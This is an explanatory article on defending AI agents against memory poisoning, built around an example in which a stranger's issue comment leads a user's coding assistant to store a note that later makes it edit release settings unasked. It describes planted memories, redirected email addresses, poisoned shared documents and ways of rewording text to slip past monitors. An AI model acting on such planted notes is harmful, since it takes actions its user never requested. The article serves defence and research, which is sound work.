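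If Ruth lets all her agents together spend $5 a day, a poisoned item can't cost her more than that in model fees on any one day. But the allowance renews each morning, so the item can keep costing her up to $5 a day until she finds it and removes every copy.

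## Protecting memory and undoing the damage

A spending limit caps how much money Ruth can lose to the stranger's line, but the line stays in her notes file. Her harness could have stopped the line when the assistant wrote it, while it was in storage, when the file loaded, or when the assistant acted on it.

### Before the agent stores an item

An agent doesn't need write access to every file that affects its behaviour. RTW-A, a defence proposed in Zha and Wang's study of agent worms, seals the files that define an agent's identity and core rules. The agent can't change them while it runs, and an administrator updates them through a separate, signed route. Sealing would have kept Ruth's policy file intact, but it doesn't suit her notes file, which is only useful if the assistant can add to it.

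The harness could ask Ruth to approve each new note instead. The prompt would have to show the note's source as well as its text, because a rule about release settings could plausibly be a real requirement of her project. This is practical for an assistant that saves one or two notes per session, but a memory system that extracts dozens of facts from every conversation would soon cause approval fatigue.

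A model can also judge which memories to store. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), using an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker is an ordinary user who claims that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number, so that later questions return the wrong records. The defence gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1, based on checks of the agent's code and answer, and stores only those with high scores.

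With GPT-4o-mini, the first filter rejected all 23 candidates, which kept the attacks out but left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of the 82 were attacks. Every accepted item had a perfect score of 1.0, so a second filter at loading, with a threshold of 0.5, would have removed none of them.

Both models are old, and a newer one might judge better. But the test favoured the defence by letting it compare the agent's answers with known correct ones. The same model served as agent and judge, so wording that misled the agent could also mislead the judge.

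In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) give the agent stricter instructions about what to save. Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness and an optional screen that reviews memories when they are loaded. They report that it greatly reduces successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. In one of their attacks, an email claims that a colleague has a new address, and the agent later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. An honest email about a new address would look the same, so the agent can't tell from the wording whether to save the claim.

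### Why a label disappears when the session ends

The source of a claim is more informative, if the harness keeps a record of it. FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, labels outside text while a session runs. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents save a document in one session and retrieve it in the next. The label was gone in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

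Untrusted content can lose its label when it is saved to memory, because the label isn't part of the text. Suppose the harness marks a stranger's comment as untrusted, and the agent then summarises the session. The summary should count as untrusted too. But if the harness saves only its text, the next session loads it from the agent's own notes file, which the agent trusts, with no sign that a stranger supplied one of the claims. The harness therefore has to store the label with each saved item and copy it to anything the agent later derives from that item.

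Under this rule, a single comment makes the whole summary untrusted, including what Ruth said in the same session. Summarising each source separately would keep her instructions apart from the stranger's claim.

Ahad and colleagues' own defence, MP-IFC, stores the label "external" with each uploaded document. When such a document loads, the harness removes wording that specifies which data fields a report must include. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks. In a breakdown by model, the defence stopped all 24 financial attacks, but on health records it stopped 13 of 15 with two of the models and failed with two others, which inferred the forbidden fields from other text in the store. An attacker could also reword the instruction to avoid the removal step, and a summary of an external document can still enter the store with an internal label.

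Systems should treat content with no origin label as untrusted. In *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026), a provenance check screened 2,250 conversation turns and blocked none, because the data had no field for origin and the check treated every turn as coming from the user.

### Typed memory, step by step

Zha and Wang's typed memory limits what form a stored item can take. It works in three steps:

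1. The agent writes its proposed memories to a candidate store, which never loads automatically.
2. A program outside the model tests each candidate and moves those that pass to a trusted store.
3. At loading, the harness puts only certain fields of the trusted items into the context, in a fixed format. The original text stays out.

A candidate c passes the second step only if it meets five conditions:

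Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max

The symbol ∧ means "and". The model can propose a memory but can't approve it. A candidate memory must fit a predefined form, come from an accepted source and apply only where permitted. Its authority and lifetime must each stay below a set limit.

The stranger's line fails the first condition, because the schema excludes free-form instructions about future work. Ruth's preference for short commit messages would pass if the schema had a field for commit style. But the schema also excludes executable commands, so the assistant couldn't save the one that runs the tests, and Ruth would have to put it in a sealed file herself. A lesson such as "when a leap-year test fails, check the century rule first" would probably be lost too, although lessons like this make memory worth having. Zha and Wang accept this loss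 of expressiveness in exchange for safety.

Typed memory is much better at excluding instructions than at excluding false facts. A false email address for a colleague still fits a contact field, so only the source condition could reject it, for example by requiring that addresses come from the company directory.

### Expiry and monitoring in storage

An expiry date limits how long a bad item can do harm, but the harness has to set the date. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack that stayed effective through 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the memory system merged, updated and forgot entries. An attacker can word the planted item to seem important, which protects it from a system that forgets whatever seems unimportant. A fixed date removes the item anyway, but it also removes good notes, so Ruth would have to renew the ones she wants.

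Another approach looks for items that load suspiciously often. In Ahad and colleagues' tests, three agents with different jobs shared a store, and a planted policy document had to reach all of them to do the most harm. Their monitor gives each document m a score:

WRC(m) = average over all pairs of queries of [distance between the two queries × 1 if both retrieve m, otherwise 0]

Wide retrieval coverage (WRC) is high for a document that turns up for very different queries. The planted documents scored between 1.48 and 1.54 and the ordinary ones scored zero, so the monitor separated them perfectly. With three queries, the formula can't give a score above 1.5, so the researchers probably scaled it differently, which wouldn't change the ranking.

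Ahad and colleagues also tried to evade the monitor by applying five strategies to each of five original documents, producing 25 modified versions. Eleven scored below the threshold, but none of those still worked as an attack. This is better than testing only known attacks, though an attacker who could keep revising the text against the monitor would be a harder test. They acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, could get past the monitor. A genuine company-wide policy might also set off false alarms, since all three agents would have good reason to retrieve it.

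### Loading memory as information

A stored item should enter the context at low priority, as information from a named source. OpenAI's ranking puts user messages below system messages, but Zha and Wang found that models obeyed planted text more often when it was loaded as part of a user message. Moving notes from the system prompt to a user message could therefore make an attack more likely to work. It seems safer to load them the way a harness loads tool results, though no role guarantees that the model will treat them as data.

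In Sunil and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate also rose with the number of past records the agent loaded, from 6% with three to 20% with five and 38% with ten. The tests used one pair of patients and one question, so the trend is more reliable than the exact rates. Loading fewer records is an easy precaution, but it will leave out some useful ones.

Bhowmik measured how often memory defences interfere when nobody is attacking. He ran four of them on long conversations from a public dataset, so every block was a false alarm:

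| Defence | Stage | Blocked | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | Writing | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Provenance check | Writing | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Model that looks for suspicious turns | Writing | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
| Model that screens retrieved memories | Loading | 2.2% of 7,650 judgements | 3.0% |

The screen applied when memories were loaded withheld 2.2% of them, which left 14.9% of questions without at least one memory. A blind audit of 50 dropped memories found a good reason to drop only two of them. The screen checked each short memory without the user's question or the conversation the memory came from, and it could repeat the same mistake every time that memory came up.

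None of the defences made the agent's answers measurably less accurate, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Another defence, A-MemGuard, did worse in tests by Ahad and colleagues. It looks for memories that disagree with the rest, but it blocked eight of ten legitimate policy documents and missed half of the planted ones.

### Stricter checks on the resulting actions

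Some false items will get through, so RTW-A also restricts what the agent can do after loading them. It has two rules:

- The harness refuses to load a file containing outside text while the agent holds high-risk permissions.
- Once the agent has read outside text, high-risk actions are blocked or need approval until the context is reset or a check outside the model clears the text.

High-risk actions include sending messages, running shell commands and changing permissions. The agent can still summarise or analyse what it has read. The rules would be a nuisance for Ruth, because the assistant would need her approval to run the tests after reading an issue. The first rule also applies to whole files, so one line from a stranger would keep all her notes out of an ordinary session.

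Zha and Wang prove that under these rules no outside text can get from a stored file into the context and then cause a high-risk action. The proof assumes that labels last across sessions and that the harness checks every load and action and blocks high-risk actions outright. If a person approves a high-risk action instead, the attack can continue. Promoting text to trusted memory also clears its label, so a false address that passes the typed-memory test could still redirect an email.

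In tests on one framework, RTW-A stopped every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They didn't report a false alarm rate or test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

### When the team blames the model

If all these checks fail, someone has to work out why the agent misbehaved. Ahad and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose agents put customer numbers in reports to the board, against company policy. The cause is a false compliance document in the agents' shared memory, but the company assumes the model is at fault and retrains it. The problem returns, and the company retrains the model again.

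Ahad and colleagues tested three automated methods of diagnosing failures on 64 cases caused by planted documents. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed half of them to the model, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The researchers also argue that no examination of session logs and model behaviour can distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model.

That seems too strong, because in 59 of 65 cases the model's own reasoning cited the planted document as the authority for what it did. An investigator who read the reasoning could look up who had added that document. It would also help to run the same model on the same task with an empty memory. If the fault disappears, retraining is the wrong remedy.

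Ahad and colleagues extend this experiment to single items. They remove the most frequently retrieved item, run the task several times, put the item back if the fault persists, and move on to the next. The method identified the planted item in 21 of 24 usable attack scenarios and flagged no items in 14 harmless ones. In the three failures, clinical vocabulary in the store caused the model to keep including patient identifiers even without the planted document.

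### Finding every copy

Removing one memory item at a time fails if two items support the same faulty behaviour, because either one is enough to sustain it. Testing combinations quickly becomes laborious, since ten suspect items have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for auditing memory after an attack, works well when poisoned items are few and isolated. If they support one another, the paper suggests restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning all of it.

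Yang and colleagues found that later entries can repeat an original item, so recovery also has to remove those entries. Searching for the original words will miss a paraphrase. It is more reliable to keep a record of derivation, with an arrow from x to y whenever the harness had x in the context while the agent wrote y. Everything reachable from the poisoned item along these arrows is then suspect, including notes, summaries, skill files and settings.

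This list will be too long, because most of what an agent writes while a bad note is in its context is unrelated to that note. It is still a much better starting point than the whole store. If the list covers nearly everything, restoring a version from before the attack is quicker, but this loses the good notes written since.

### Holding changes back until the end of the task

Restoring files is easier if the agent hasn't changed the real ones yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a database transaction to a whole task:

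1. The agent edits a separate copy of the files, and later steps of the task read that copy.
2. Emails and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. Cordon records which results led to which changes and messages.
4. At the end, it checks the task as a whole. It then applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows whose steps were risky only in combination, such as reading a log that contains a password and then posting a summary of it. Cordon stopped all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. The researchers designed the workflows around the types of risk that Cordon checks for, so the results don't measure how well it would stop unfamiliar attacks.

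They also ran five scripted failures three times each and tried to undo the damage:

| Method | Median time to undo | Typical number of differences left | Task could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git, the usual version-control program, left new files behind when it restored old ones. Even a full clean-up didn't restore changed file permissions.

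On the risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds with Cordon when a person approved everything, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon can't undo changes made through tools it doesn't control or recall a message that has been sent.

Late discovery is a more serious limitation for poisoned memory. Cordon discards changes from a task that fails its check, but a false note may look harmless and pass. By the time someone discovers the note, several later tasks will have been committed, and undoing them requires version history or backups.

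### What can be reversed

Recovery starts with stopping the agent and its timers, since a scheduled run could otherwise write the injected item back during the clean-up. The remaining steps depend on what changed.

| Damage | Repair | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory items and skill files | Delete the item and whatever derives from it | Copies in other agents' memories |
| Files and settings | Restore an earlier version | Good edits made since then have to be redone |
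| Exposed credentials | Revoke them and issue new ones | Anything the attacker has already done or copied |
| Emails and posts | Send a correction | The recipients have read the original |
| A published release | Withdraw it | Copies that users have installed |

Nobody can make leaked data secret again.

### Ruth finds the line

The next time Ruth starts the assistant, she asks it to correct a spelling mistake in the documentation. With the policy rule gone, the assistant edits the release settings as well. This time Ruth notices, because the settings file is under version control and appears in the list of edits.

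She suspects the model and considers switching to another. First, she repeats the request on two copies of the repository as it was before the session, one with the notes file and one without. The assistant changes the settings only when it has the notes. She then removes the notes one at a time, and the unwanted edit stops when she removes the line about release settings.

She searches the transcripts her harness keeps for the line and finds the session in which the assistant wrote it, just after reading the stranger's comment. She then checks what the assistant wrote in every later session that loaded the line. She finds the missing policy rule and a second note, added that morning, saying that releases depend on the date module. A text search would have missed this note because it shares few words with the first.

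Ruth deletes both notes and restores the release settings from version control. The policy file isn't in version control, so she recovers it from a backup of her computer and moves it to a folder the assistant can't write to. No release has gone out since the settings changed, and the assistant has sent no email. She still replaces the token used to publish releases, because the transcripts show which commands ran but not every file those commands read.

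The comment is still on the tracker, and the assistant may propose the same note when it next reads that issue. Ruth has changed the harness so that each new note includes its source and needs her approval.
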